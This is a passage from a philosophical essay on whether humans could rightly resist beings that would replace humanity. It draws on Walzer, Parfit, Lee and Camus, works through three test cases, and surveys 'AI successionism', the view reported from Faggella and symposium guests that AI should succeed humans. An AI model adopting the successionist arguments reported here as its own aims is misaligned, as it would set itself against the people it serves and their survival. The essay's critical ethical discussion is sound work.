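A justified replacer killed by a resister had a right to life, and her family can demand an explanation and amends. Walzer cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations, but Walzer wants something closer to punishment. He is drawn to the view in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill for a cause they believe in and then accept their own execution, though he thinks the play exaggerates a sensible doctrine. He thinks a specific crime calls for a specific penalty, after which a person's hands can be clean again.

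Politicians with dirty hands are seldom punished, because nobody has the authority to punish them. If any replacers survived the war, they might be a suitable court for the resisters. A resister who sincerely believed that she had done a necessary wrong would have reason to surrender to them for judgment. If she would rather be honoured by other humans, we may doubt that she thinks she did wrong.

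But punishing her alone would be unfair. Ten billion people would owe her their lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it hypocritical for citizens to benefit from a leader's crime while shaming only the leader. Those who wanted her to do it share her guilt, unlike the collaborators who opposed her, though they too may owe the victims' families something if they are alive because of what she did.

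Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that people can have dirty hands if they proceed knowing that innocent people will die, and that Walzer was wrong to reserve the term for those who kill the innocent intentionally. If he is right, a saboteur who cuts the power to a radar station, knowing that this will also kill patients in the replacer hospital next door, has a moral debt to their families even though she didn't intend the deaths.

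Beings who never come to exist are in a different position. On the figures used earlier, a human victory could prevent 8,000 billion units of welfare, nearly all of it in lives that would then never begin. A thoughtful resister could regret this immense loss, but she would have nobody to apologise to and no family to compensate. One dead guard may therefore have a stronger claim on her than 100 billion possible people. The size of the loss matters much more to whether she should have fought than to what she owes afterwards. Living replacers who had hoped to have children could complain about their own disappointment, which is a real but far smaller loss.

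The resisters cannot settle these debts by pointing to a good outcome. Walzer remarks that the victims of a political crime might absolve the person who committed it once they see the happy result, but that history has no power to do so. Here, judged impartially, even the result is bad. The Confessor in Yudkowsky's story, who committed a terrible murder when he was young, wonders whether saving humanity finally makes up for it. He knows he has just helped to kill fifteen billion people, none of whom had any power to forgive him for that murder.

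Surrender also leaves a moral remainder. Even if the president is right to decide that humanity should give way, she has abandoned people who trusted her to protect them, including children too young to agree to anything. If the replacers mean to kill everyone, nobody will be left for her to compensate, so she must make any amends beforehand. She can tell people the truth about what she has agreed to, and bargain for time, for painless deaths, or for ships to carry away anyone who refuses to die.

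After that, the debt passes to the replacers. They will have the planet, and only they will be left to acknowledge what they did to get it. They could keep whatever promises they made to the last humans and teach their children about the people who used to live there. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, did not regard soldiers who had killed in war as murderers, but he thought they should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. The replacers are kind enough that they might want to do at least as much.

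## Whether resistance would be a moral error, and how far it could be excused

Someone who thinks the resisters are simply in error could argue like this:

1. Replacement would be impartially better than anything the resisters could achieve by fighting.
2. Nobody's rights rule replacement out, so the replacers may go ahead.
3. People who do only what they may do keep their own right not to be attacked.
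4. Loyalty does not justify harming people who have kept that right.
5. The resisters have no other justification for harming them.

If all five premises are true, a resister who harms the replacers acts wrongly. The argument does not apply to a resister who hides, refuses to help, or jams a machine without hurting anyone.

A consequentialist can argue more briefly that if people must always do what makes the outcome best, and replacement is best, then fighting is wrong, and so is hiding if it causes delay. But that will persuade only other consequentialists. The longer argument is harder to dismiss because its proponents grant that people have rights and may sometimes favour their own side.

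| Premise | Who accepts it | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replacement is better | Everyone who accepts the stipulation; Shiller argues for a version of it | Williams, who thinks the comparison makes no sense |
| 2. The replacers may go ahead | Consequentialists such as Singer; others only for some methods of replacement | Anyone who thinks the surgeon may not kill his visitor, if the replacers mean to kill people merely to make room |
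| 3. They keep their right not to be attacked | McMahan, Frowe and Quong | Steinhoff |
| 4. Loyalty does not justify harming them | Singer and Savulescu, who see loyalty to a species as a prejudice | Defenders of Scheffler's original prerogative, if the multiplier is high enough |
| 5. Nothing else does either | McMahan and Frowe | Quong, for people saving their own lives; Walzer, perhaps, in a supreme emergency |

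Shiller argues for replacing humanity, but he claims too little to show that resistance in general would be wrong. He denies that his proposal would justify forcing extinction on people who object to it, and he imagines humanity dying out over several generations in the company of its artificial children. He also leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to carry on, since a right to reproductive autonomy might permit people to keep having ordinary babies. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. His argument counts against a resister who burns down a workshop where a willing couple is building an artificial child, but not against one who shoots at invaders.

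One of Shiller's arguments should worry the resisters. Most of us think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own profit, even though the people who suffered, like those who live after Alma depletes the resources, would not otherwise have existed. So the objection must be that we could have brought about better lives and chose worse ones. Shiller cannot find a principled difference between that objection and a reason to create beings who would live better than humans. He adds that if future harms counted and future benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any large policy, because nearly all of them do some harm. A resister who campaigns against climate change for the sake of people not yet born therefore cannot ignore the replacers' descendants merely because they do not exist yet.

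Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The resisters' defenders can do the same with the argument for error, provided they say which premise is false. If the replacers plan to kill people to make room for happier beings, the second premise is surely false. But that premise is very plausible for the fertility clinics that kill, sterilise and deceive nobody, and a resister there has no life to defend. If she breaks a nurse's arm to close a clinic, she can cite only her loyalty, and she is plainly in error unless it is wrong in itself to let humanity disappear.

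### Lee and Virginia

Robert E. Lee's decision to fight for Virginia in 1861 is a good test of the premise about loyalty, because he thought his own side was making a mistake. Lee, a Virginian and a colonel in the United States Army, called secession "nothing but revolution". On 18 April, the day after Virginia's convention voted to secede, an adviser to President Lincoln sounded him out about commanding the army that would put down the rebellion. Lee refused and resigned two days later.

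Lee explained his decision in letters reproduced in the National Park Service's *Lee's Resignation Letters*. He told his sister, who supported the Union, that he saw no necessity for the conflict but could not raise his hand "against my relatives, my children, my home". He wrote to a cousin who stayed in the Union army that he entirely agreed with him about allegiance, and was describing his own choice so "that you may do better". Someone who accepts that replacement would be better but fights it anyway could explain the choice in much the same way.

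The war that followed freed four million people, and few of us now think that Lee's love of Virginia justified him in leading armies against the side that freed them. That love was sincere, and he lost his home and a career of more than thirty years because of it. His sister never spoke to him again. A resister's sincerity and sacrifices do not justify her resistance either.

Lee also had a choice, despite his loyalty. The historian Elizabeth Brown Pryor writes in American Heritage's *Robert E. Lee's "Severest Struggle"* that about 40 per cent of the officers from Virginia stayed with the federal forces. One of them was George Thomas, whose relatives asked him to change his name. Others refused to fight for either side, including Alfred Mordecai, a North Carolinian who resigned his commission and turned down a post with the Confederacy. Lee wrote on 20 April that he wanted only to stay at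 home, but by 23 April he had accepted command of Virginia's forces, and he went on to lead two invasions of the North. If he had stopped at resigning, he would have resembled a human who refuses to work for the replacers, and we would judge him far less harshly.

However, Lee's loyalty was less pure than his letters suggest. HistoryNet describes him as attached to the slaveholding South as well as to Virginia, the United States and later the Confederacy. He thought slavery was the best relation between the races while they lived together, and called Lincoln's final Emancipation Proclamation "a savage and brutal policy". Pryor adds that Lee tried to postpone the release of a large number of slaves freed by his father-in-law's will. Almost a third of Virginians were enslaved, and he was not fighting for them. To see what loyalty alone can justify, we would need a Virginian who hated slavery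 and still fought for Virginia. I suspect most people would condemn him too, but Lee's case does not prove it.

The stakes were also different, because Virginia and Lee both survived Virginia's defeat, while humanity would not survive replacement. Lee asked for a pardon a few months after the defeat.

Most importantly, the people whom a Union victory freed already existed, and slaveholders were wronging them every day. The happier beings who might replace humans are not enslaved in the meantime. Humans also have a right to their lives, whereas slaveholders had no right to what they stood to lose. Humans would be in Lee's position if they had enslaved the replacers and fought to keep them, but not if they were only defending their own lives against a plan for a happier world.

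### Empires that promised improvement

Someone who sympathises with the resisters might compare them instead to people who fought colonial rule. France, for example, claimed a mission to civilise Algeria. The novelist Albert Camus investigated a famine in Algeria's Kabylia region in 1939 and blamed colonial economic policy. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Joining the chorus* (2014), a plan to give civil and voting rights to a little over 20,000 Algerian Muslims had failed. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, protesters in the town of Sétif murdered more than a hundred French residents in May 1945, and soldiers and vigilantes responded by killing more than 15,000 Arabs and Berbers.

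An Algerian who fought French rule was therefore resisting rulers whose claim to benefit Algerians was false, whereas the benefits of replacement are real by stipulation. The cases would be alike only if French rule really had made Algerians healthier, richer and better governed. Even then, I think Algerians would have been entitled to get rid of it, because they had never agreed to it and, as with the surgeon's visitor, a better result would not have made up for that.

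But an empire promises to benefit the people it rules, while the replacers promise humans nothing, since the benefits go to somebody else. They are more like settlers who justified taking land by saying they would farm it more productively. Sometimes the settlers did grow more food and fed more people than had lived there before. Hardly anyone now thinks that bigger harvests entitled them to kill the inhabitants, or that the inhabitants were mistaken to fight back.

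A consequentialist could answer that the inhabitants suffered so terribly that the outcome was not better, and that we are reacting to the settlers' cruelty and lies. That may explain part of our reaction. But the inhabitants would still have had every reason to say that the land and their lives were not the settlers' to redistribute, even if the settlers had been honest, killed painlessly and gone on to feed ten people for every one they killed.

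### Clare's defence

If the argument for error succeeds, a resister should have stood aside, but we still have to decide how much to blame her. The criminal law draws a similar distinction. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) quotes the United States Supreme Court's statement that guilt requires a criminal intention as well as a wrongful act. A sleepwalker who knocks a replacer off a roof has no such intention. A resister who aims a rifle at a replacer out of love for humanity still means to kill, so any excuse she has must rest on something other than a lack of intention.

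Parfit's Clare has an excuse for saving her own child instead of several strangers. Her consequentialism applies to motives as well as acts. For most people, the motives with the best overall results include a strong love for their children, even though that love will sometimes lead them to act wrongly. So Parfit thinks Clare need not feel remorse for acting on her love.

One might object that it would have been better if Clare had never loved her child, since several people are dead. She can reply that she had no reason to expect her love to lead to their deaths. She also could not have stopped loving him when she learned that the strangers were in danger, because people can change their deepest motives only slowly.

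This does not make the rescue right. Parfit argues that a good motive can lead to a wrong act. He imagines a criminal who will kill a man's children unless the man performs an obscene act on film. The man ought to agree, even though he knows that the criminal will later threaten to release the film unless he helps with some minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. He is right to let himself become someone who will commit those crimes, but he still acts wrongly each time he commits one. Similarly, it could be right to be loyal to humanity but wrong to do what that loyalty prompts.

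A resister who wants Clare's defence must show that her loyalty was a good motive to have, and that she could not have lost it in time. It probably was a good motive until the replacers arrived, since it led people to send help to strangers without asking what they were like. The second condition is harder to meet. Clare had only minutes, but if the replacers gave fifty years' notice, people could try to loosen their attachment to the species, and could bring up their children to feel it less. A resister who fought on the first day would therefore have a much better excuse than one who fought in the fiftieth year.

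How far loyalty excuses a resister also depends on what it made her do. In another of Parfit's examples, Clare refuses to kill someone although his death would make the outcome better. She is strongly disposed not to kill, and it would be wrong for her to lose that disposition. So the best motives for a person to have include a deep reluctance to kill as well as love for her own. A resister who cannot bring herself to hand over her neighbours is acting on such motives, but to shoot a justified replacer she would have to overcome her reluctance to kill.

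### Wrong but admirable

Some philosophers think we can go further than withholding blame. In *Goods and Virtues* (1983), Michael Slote describes a father who misleads the police about where his son is hiding after committing a serious crime. The father admits that he has no moral justification for helping his son escape, but feels that he must do it anyway. Slote thinks we can admire a trait like the father's devotion even though we cannot separate it from a tendency to act wrongly. He makes a similar claim about the painter Paul Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's telling abandoned his family to paint in Tahiti. Slote thinks we can admire Gauguin's single-minded pursuit of his art without admiring how he treated his family.

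Baron (1986), in *On Admirable Immorality*, concludes that Slote has not shown that any trait is both immoral and admirable. She points out that if Gauguin had been willing to murder people for art supplies, we would no longer admire his commitment. Perhaps we admire devotion only when it has limits. The father would lose most of our sympathy if he shot the officer at the door. On this view, a resister's courage and devotion could be admirable only if she would refuse to do some things for humanity, such as bombing the replacers' schools.

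Susan Wolf's example in "Morality and Partiality" (1992) is harder, because the parent's devotion would harm an innocent person. A woman's son has committed a crime, and she must decide whether to hide him from the police, knowing that another man will go to prison for it if she does. Wolf accepts that impartial morality forbids the woman to hide him, but questions whether a mother must treat that as decisive when so much of the meaning of her life depends on her son.

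To use Wolf's defence, a resister would need a bond with humanity that mattered to her in this way. Most people have such bonds with a few humans, and resisters who were protecting their families could appeal to them. The defence is less believable for someone who has never much liked other people and first claims to love humanity when the replacers arrive. Even the mother in Wolf's example could not give the innocent man in prison a reason that would make his sentence just. Anyone who cites Slote or Wolf to defend a resister concedes that she acted wrongly but asks us to think well of her anyway.

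People whom a loyal man has harmed have less reason to dwell on his loyalty, as reactions to Robert E. Lee's death in 1870 show. A Philadelphia newspaper observed that many Northerners preferred to dwell on his personal virtues (Public Discourse, 2024). Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said he was sincerely glad if Lee had gone to heaven, but that Lee had got there in spite of the liberation of four million slaves. Similarly, the replacers might well admire the courage of a resister who bombed their hospital, but it would be a lot to ask them to honour her publicly.

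### Camus and his mother

Camus is often quoted as someone who openly chose loyalty over justice. In December 1957, two days after he received the Nobel Prize, an Algerian challenged him at a meeting in Stockholm about his silence on Algeria's war of independence. Rebels were setting off bombs in Algiers, where his mother lived. According to *Le Monde*, Camus answered, "I believe in justice, but I will defend my mother before justice." His Swedish translator remembered a different reply. In that version, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, Camus said his mother might be on one of the trams people were bombing, and added, "If that is justice, then I prefer my mother."

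In *Le Monde*'s version, Camus chooses his mother over justice, which is close to Wolf's example. In the translator's version, he doubts that blowing up a tram full of passengers is justice at all. A resister who followed this second version would reject the premise that the replacers may go ahead, and would not be admitting any error.

Carroll (2010), in *Justice maintenant*, argues that Camus never gave up on justice and rejected only a kind that kills innocent people. He notes that even in *Le Monde*'s version, Camus promised to defend his mother before justice, not instead of it. But Carroll also quotes a letter Camus wrote a few weeks earlier, which is harder to reconcile with this reading. In it, Camus declared that no cause, even one that had remained innocent and just, would ever part him from his mother, whom he called the greatest cause he knew. That does sound like putting her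 first, though Camus could have refused to be parted from her without being willing to kill for her.

A critic in The New York Review of Books argues that defending his mother required Camus to support the French army's campaign in Algeria, but his conduct suggests otherwise. Loyalty, for Camus, meant refusing to sacrifice people to a cause. He had called for a truce to protect civilians on both sides, and he wrote privately to protest against some 150 death sentences that the French government had passed on Algerian fighters. Some years before, he had told a friend who had joined the Communist Party that he would always defend him against the firing squad, whereas the friend would have to approve of Camus being shot.

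If a resister takes this as her model, it limits what she may do as well as what the replacers may do. She may reject any plan that kills her mother, but if the resisters plan to bomb a tram that a replacer's mother rides, the replacer can repeat Camus's words to them.

### Fear, duress and honest mistakes

People forgive a great deal when someone acts in the belief that they are about to die. In 1884, two shipwrecked English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy who was already close to death. The court convicted them of murder and sentenced them to hang, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The killing was wrong, but hardly anybody wanted to treat the sailors as ordinary murderers.

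German criminal law turns this reaction into a rule. It excuses a person who breaks the law to avert an immediate danger to life, limb or liberty that she cannot avert in any other way, unless she can reasonably be expected to bear the danger, for instance because she caused it. The danger must threaten her, a relative or someone else close to her. A mother who killed a justified replacer to save her children would have a strong claim to this excuse. A woman of eighty whom the replacers would leave in peace, and who killed one out of loyalty to humanity, would have no claim to it, because the rule does not cover acts done to save strangers.

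Fear is also a poor excuse for a campaign that takes years to plan. A man who grabs a gun as the replacers break down his door may be too frightened to think, but a committee choosing targets for next spring has time to consider whether attacking them is right. If the replacers would let everyone live out their lives and only prevent another generation, a resister's excuse would be grief more than fear. Grief can make violence easier to understand, but few people would accept it as an excuse for killing.

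Duress in the strict sense would apply mostly to conscripts. Suppose a human army shoots anyone who refuses to fight, and a young man who thinks humanity should give way fires at the replacers to save himself. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, his defence would depend on whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted the threat. Under English law, which is stricter, duress is not a defence to murder. Whichever rule is better, much of the blame for what he does belongs to the officers who threatened him.

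A resister might also study the moral arguments carefully and conclude, honestly but wrongly, that loyalty permitted her to kill. Whether this excuses her is the same question as whether it excuses replacers who kill humans because they mistakenly believe that a better outcome entitles them to. Anyone who excuses the replacers because they reasoned carefully should excuse her too. If anything, she has the stronger excuse, because the replacers are wiser and were more likely to notice their mistake.

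### Suspicious origins on both sides

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with people's biases in favour of their own sex, subculture or race, and asks readers to set it aside. Psychologists have found that such biases can form on trivial grounds. In an experiment by Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971), researchers told schoolboys that they were being grouped by which of two abstract painters they preferred, but actually grouped them at random. The boys then divided small sums of money between others whom they knew only by number and group, and most favoured their own group. If people can become partial to such a group within an hour, the strength of a resister's feeling for humanity is poor evidence that humanity has a special claim on her.

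Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a similar explanation of the opposite view, that AI ought to replace us. He argues that people who build AI feel a painful tension, because most of them know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The prospect of human obsolescence is also sad. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true. If AIs are our children, or humans are too cruel to deserve the future, or the change is inevitable, then the builders are doing something noble and need not grieve. Kulveit thinks these ideologies are false and dangerous, but he says explicitly that his account of why they spread does not show that they are.

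One reader replied that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since their beliefs also meet psychological needs. Kulveit partly agreed, and said he had notes on the spread of beliefs about doom. The reply is fair. This kind of explanation shows that a belief's popularity, or how strongly people hold it, is weak evidence for it. The belief may still be true, and people may have good arguments for it as well as suspicious motives.

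The thought experiment stipulates that the replacement would be better, so the two explanations bear only on what people conclude from that. A resister may be too quick to think that loyalty permits her to fight, and a collaborator too quick to think that everyone must give way. But evolution probably also gave us our love for our children, and we don't take that as proof that Clare should have loved hers less. So Shiller needs a reason to distrust loyalty to the species in particular. His best reason is its resemblance to racism, but Williams and his critics disagree about whether that resemblance is more than superficial.

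Resisters and collaborators can both test their views by imagining humans as the replacers. Suppose we found a planet whose inhabitants were duller and less happy than we are, and fiercely loyal to one another, and that ending them painlessly would make room for many more happy human lives. If a resister thinks the inhabitants should give way to us, her principle is only that humans should win. A collaborator who would leave them alone, but thinks humans must give way to the replacers, should ask whether he has an argument for treating the two cases differently or just likes to think of himself as enlightened.

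## Three cases judged from start to finish

A resister can be right to fight one plan and wrong to fight another that looks almost identical. In the first two cases, replacement really would be impartially better, and the two species cannot share the Earth. The third is a present-day case in which people only claim that replacement would be better.

### The ship with a crew of 1,000

A ship is nearing Earth. Its crew of 1,000 will release a gas that painlessly kills all 10 billion humans, and they sincerely believe they ought to. The resisters have a missile that would destroy the ship and everyone on board. Talks have failed, nobody can block the gas, and there is nowhere to hide.

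Whether the crew may do this depends on why the replacers want the Earth. Claim A, that the outcome would be better, does not settle the question, and neither does the crew's sincerity.

Suppose they are safe at home and want room for descendants who would be happier than we are. They are then like the surgeon with the healthy visitor. Claim B is false, and the crew mistakenly think they may go ahead. The resisters hardly need to appeal to loyalty, because each of them is defending her own life. The crew know what the gas will do and are about to violate everyone's right to life, which makes them liable on nearly every account. Only the missile would work, and it saves ten million people for each crew member it kills. The resisters may fire it, and they wrong nobody by doing so.

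The culpability account might still protect the crew, if honest moral error excuses them. The resisters would then have to justify the missile as the lesser evil, even though their success makes the world worse. It is worse only because happier beings never come to exist, and nobody suffers by never existing. Anyone who would refuse to kill the workman, even if his death allowed five happy children to be born, has some reason to think that 1,000 deaths are a lesser evil than 10 billion killings.

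A consequentialist would deny that the crew are mistaken. If replacement is the best outcome available, firing the missile is wrong whatever the replacers want the Earth for, and the crew's deaths make it worse.

Suppose instead that the replacers are the 100 billion people in orbit who are running out of air, and that saving ten people for each one killed gives the crew a lesser-evil justification. According to McMahan, Frowe and Quong, the crew then keep their right to life. Killing the crew to save the 10 billion cannot be the lesser evil, even if there are only 1,000 of them, because it would also leave the 100 billion to die, and the crew are justified only if saving the 100 billion outweighs killing the 10 billion.

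The resisters would therefore need a permission to favour their own lives that extends to killing. McMahan and Frowe think there is no such permission. Quong thinks there is, but it is secure only when the rescue goes ahead anyway, and the missile would stop the rescue. An appeal to supreme emergency fails too, because ten replacers would die for each human saved. Steinhoff would most clearly let the resisters fire. He thinks the crew are liable however good their reasons are, and he defends McMahan's villagers even though their ratio of people killed to people saved is twice as bad.

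On most views, then, firing at justified replacers is wrong. But it would be harsh to blame anyone for it, since people with an hour to live and their children beside them have about as good an excuse as there could be.

The verdict depends on whether the replacers will die without the Earth. Suppose an engineer repairs their air supply while the ship is on its way, but the crew never hear of it. The crew now resemble the frightened resident with the knife, because they reason soundly about morality from a false belief about the facts. Thomson and McMahan would let the resisters fire, since neither requires the crew to be at fault. On Ferzan's account the crew would not be liable, so the resisters would again need a lesser-evil justification.

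### The last generation

The online essay *why i am not a successionist* presents a thought experiment in which chimps raise llamas for meat. Over time the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. In this case, humans take the place of the chimps. The replacers have built a device that will painlessly make everyone on Earth infertile, and they promise to look after the last humans until they die. The resisters can either break in at night and permanently disable the device without hurting anyone, or kill the ten replacers who operate it.

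These replacers will find it hard to claim that they are rescuing themselves, because the last humans would take about a century to die, and beings who were running out of air could not wait that long. Replacers who can wait a century probably want room for descendants. If so, they would be sterilising people against their will to benefit beings who do not exist. That is less bad than killing people for the same purpose, but it is still a serious wrong.

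The replacers need the device only for people who refuse replacement, because people who accept it can stop having children without any device. This is true even though, as the replacers might point out, many humans have accepted replacement.

A thirty-year-old woman who wants children has the clearest complaint, because the device will damage her body without her consent. She may disable it. If that were impossible, she would probably be justified in killing the operators, since many legal systems allow deadly force to prevent grave bodily injury as well as death. She may not kill them, however, because she can stop them without hurting them.

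The device does not affect an eighty-year-old woman's body. She may still break in on the younger woman's behalf if the younger woman wants her help, as anyone could when the operators are mistaken. Adults may also act for a six-year-old boy, who is too young to agree to infertility and may spend his old age among the last few people alive.

Resisters cannot justify resistance as a defence of their great-grandchildren, though some would prefer to. If the device works, those great-grandchildren will never exist, so using it cannot wrong them. If possible people could complain about not being born, the replacers' unborn descendants could complain about the resisters, and on the earlier figures they would be ten times as numerous and have better lives.

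Loyalty also gives resistance less support in this case. When the replacers meant to kill everyone, a resister relying on Scheffler's multiplier had to give human welfare 16 times its normal weight. If growing old in a childless world reduced living people's welfare by only a tenth, she would have to give their loss 160 times its normal weight. She could lower this figure by including the welfare of future human generations, but then she would be relying on people whom the device does not wrong.

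The operators might be justified if the replacers were in slow danger, for example if they live for centuries and their sun will fail in 150 years. Sterilising one person to save ten lives is much easier to defend than killing one to save ten. McMahan's villagers could jam the bomb doors because they had no duty to die for strangers. A duty to give up having children in order to save ten lives is more plausible. If humans have that duty, they are not permitted to disable the device, even harmlessly. So when the replacers really need the plan, humans have less right to obstruct it if it involves sterilisation rather than killing.

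In the ordinary version, where the replacers only want room, the resisters may disable the device but may not kill the operators. Assuming that replacement is best, a consequentialist would forbid both. Steinhoff thinks the operators are liable even if they are justified, but even liable people may not be killed unnecessarily.

Consent would reverse the verdict on disabling the device. Suppose every adult who could have children freely accepted infertility, and the replacers waited for today's children to grow up and asked them too. Using the device would then wrong nobody, and a resister who broke it would override other people's decisions about their own bodies. If she objected to the loss of humanity itself, she would be in the same position as the resister at the fertility clinics, who might at most be allowed to do the staff some harm, but not to kill them.

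### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj, thinks the people who build advanced AI should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sutner quotes him in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* as describing an entity with more capability, more intelligence and therefore more "moral value than all of humanity". Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after such systems arrive. He doubts we will have much control over this but hopes we can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

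He also holds symposia on the idea. A news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Sigal Samuel attended another, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. The audience applauded loudly. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

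Not everyone at the symposium agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Some guests wanted to merge with machines, and one of them, a biologist, said only a select group of people would make it through.

Supporters of replacement, whom Samuel calls "AI successionists", are probably few but well placed. Samuel says their view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place, but does not think the view is common. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that the movement is growing but still small. Even a small movement matters if its members work at the companies that build the most capable systems.

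The idea is also old. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that we could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants. The cosmologist Martin Rees is a more recent sympathiser, according to Faggella, who hosted him on the podcast episode *Martin Rees*. Faggella says Rees thinks it would be a greater tragedy to waste the chance of a more diverse future than to lose our species.

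Elon Musk's position is less clear. In 2015, according to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of speciesism because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace us. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) adds that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. A person could hope for superintelligence among the stars and also want humans to survive.

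Now suppose an AI company asks an engineer to help build a worthy successor, and she refuses out of loyalty to humanity. She does not have to accept that the world would be better with the successor, because this case does not stipulate it. Faggella's argument depends on the successor being conscious and having experiences worth spreading. If it turned out to be a very capable machine with no experiences, the replacement would be a catastrophe by his own standards.

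Its supporters would also have to show that replacement is better than sharing the universe. The research organisation Forethought discusses a deal in which current values would govern the space around us while AIs pursued as much value as possible far away. Torres thinks coexistence with posthumans is implausible because humans would be useless to them and in their way (*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). That fear may be realistic for some posthumans, but a successor that got rid of people for being useless would hardly be worthy.

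Even if all of this turned out in Faggella's favour, the engineer could still refuse. She takes nothing from anyone and attacks no one. The successor does not yet exist, so it has no claim on her to create it, and the hard question about harming innocent replacers does not arise. Even Shiller leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by carrying on. A strict consequentialist could say that she must help, but only if the successor would make the outcome best and her refusal would make a difference.

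Supporters sometimes reply that somebody will build the successor anyway. *why i am not a successionist* grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to leave a good AI behind. That gives some people a reason to work on making sure the successor is kind, but it does not show that this engineer has wronged anyone by not taking part.

Her refusal may also depend on what the company plans to build. Torres distinguishes AIs that would displace us from posthumans that would be transformed versions of ourselves, and an engineer who refuses out of family feeling may mind the posthumans much less. Teslo describes a "handover", in which humans survive but let an AI direct their future. The engineer may refuse to work on that too, though she would not be resisting the end of humanity.

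Guests at a symposium can give up their own future but not anyone else's, so the people who want to build a successor need permission from more than one another. If a project actually threatened the lives of people who had not agreed to it, those people could demand that their governments stop it, but they could not justify attacking the researchers. Holding a view about humanity's future threatens nobody, and violence is unnecessary while persuasion, refusal and law are still available.

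The engineer's position would change if the successor already existed. Suppose it were conscious and harmless, and she proposed to cut its power permanently because it was not human. Like the woman at the driftwood, she would then be harming somebody, and loyalty would not justify it.

The table applies three of the main views to the cases. For the device, it assumes that the replacers want only room and that most of the people affected have not agreed.

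| What the resister does | Consequentialism, if replacement is best | McMahan's view | Steinhoff's view | What would reverse the main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the ship when the crew are mistaken | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | The replacers will die without the Earth |
| Destroys the ship when the crew are justified | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | The replacers are safe without the Earth |
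| Disables the device harmlessly | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | Everyone affected has freely agreed |
| Kills the operators instead | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The resister cannot disable the device |
| Refuses to help build a successor | Wrong if her help would make a difference | Permissible | Permissible | A conscious successor exists, and she would be harming it |
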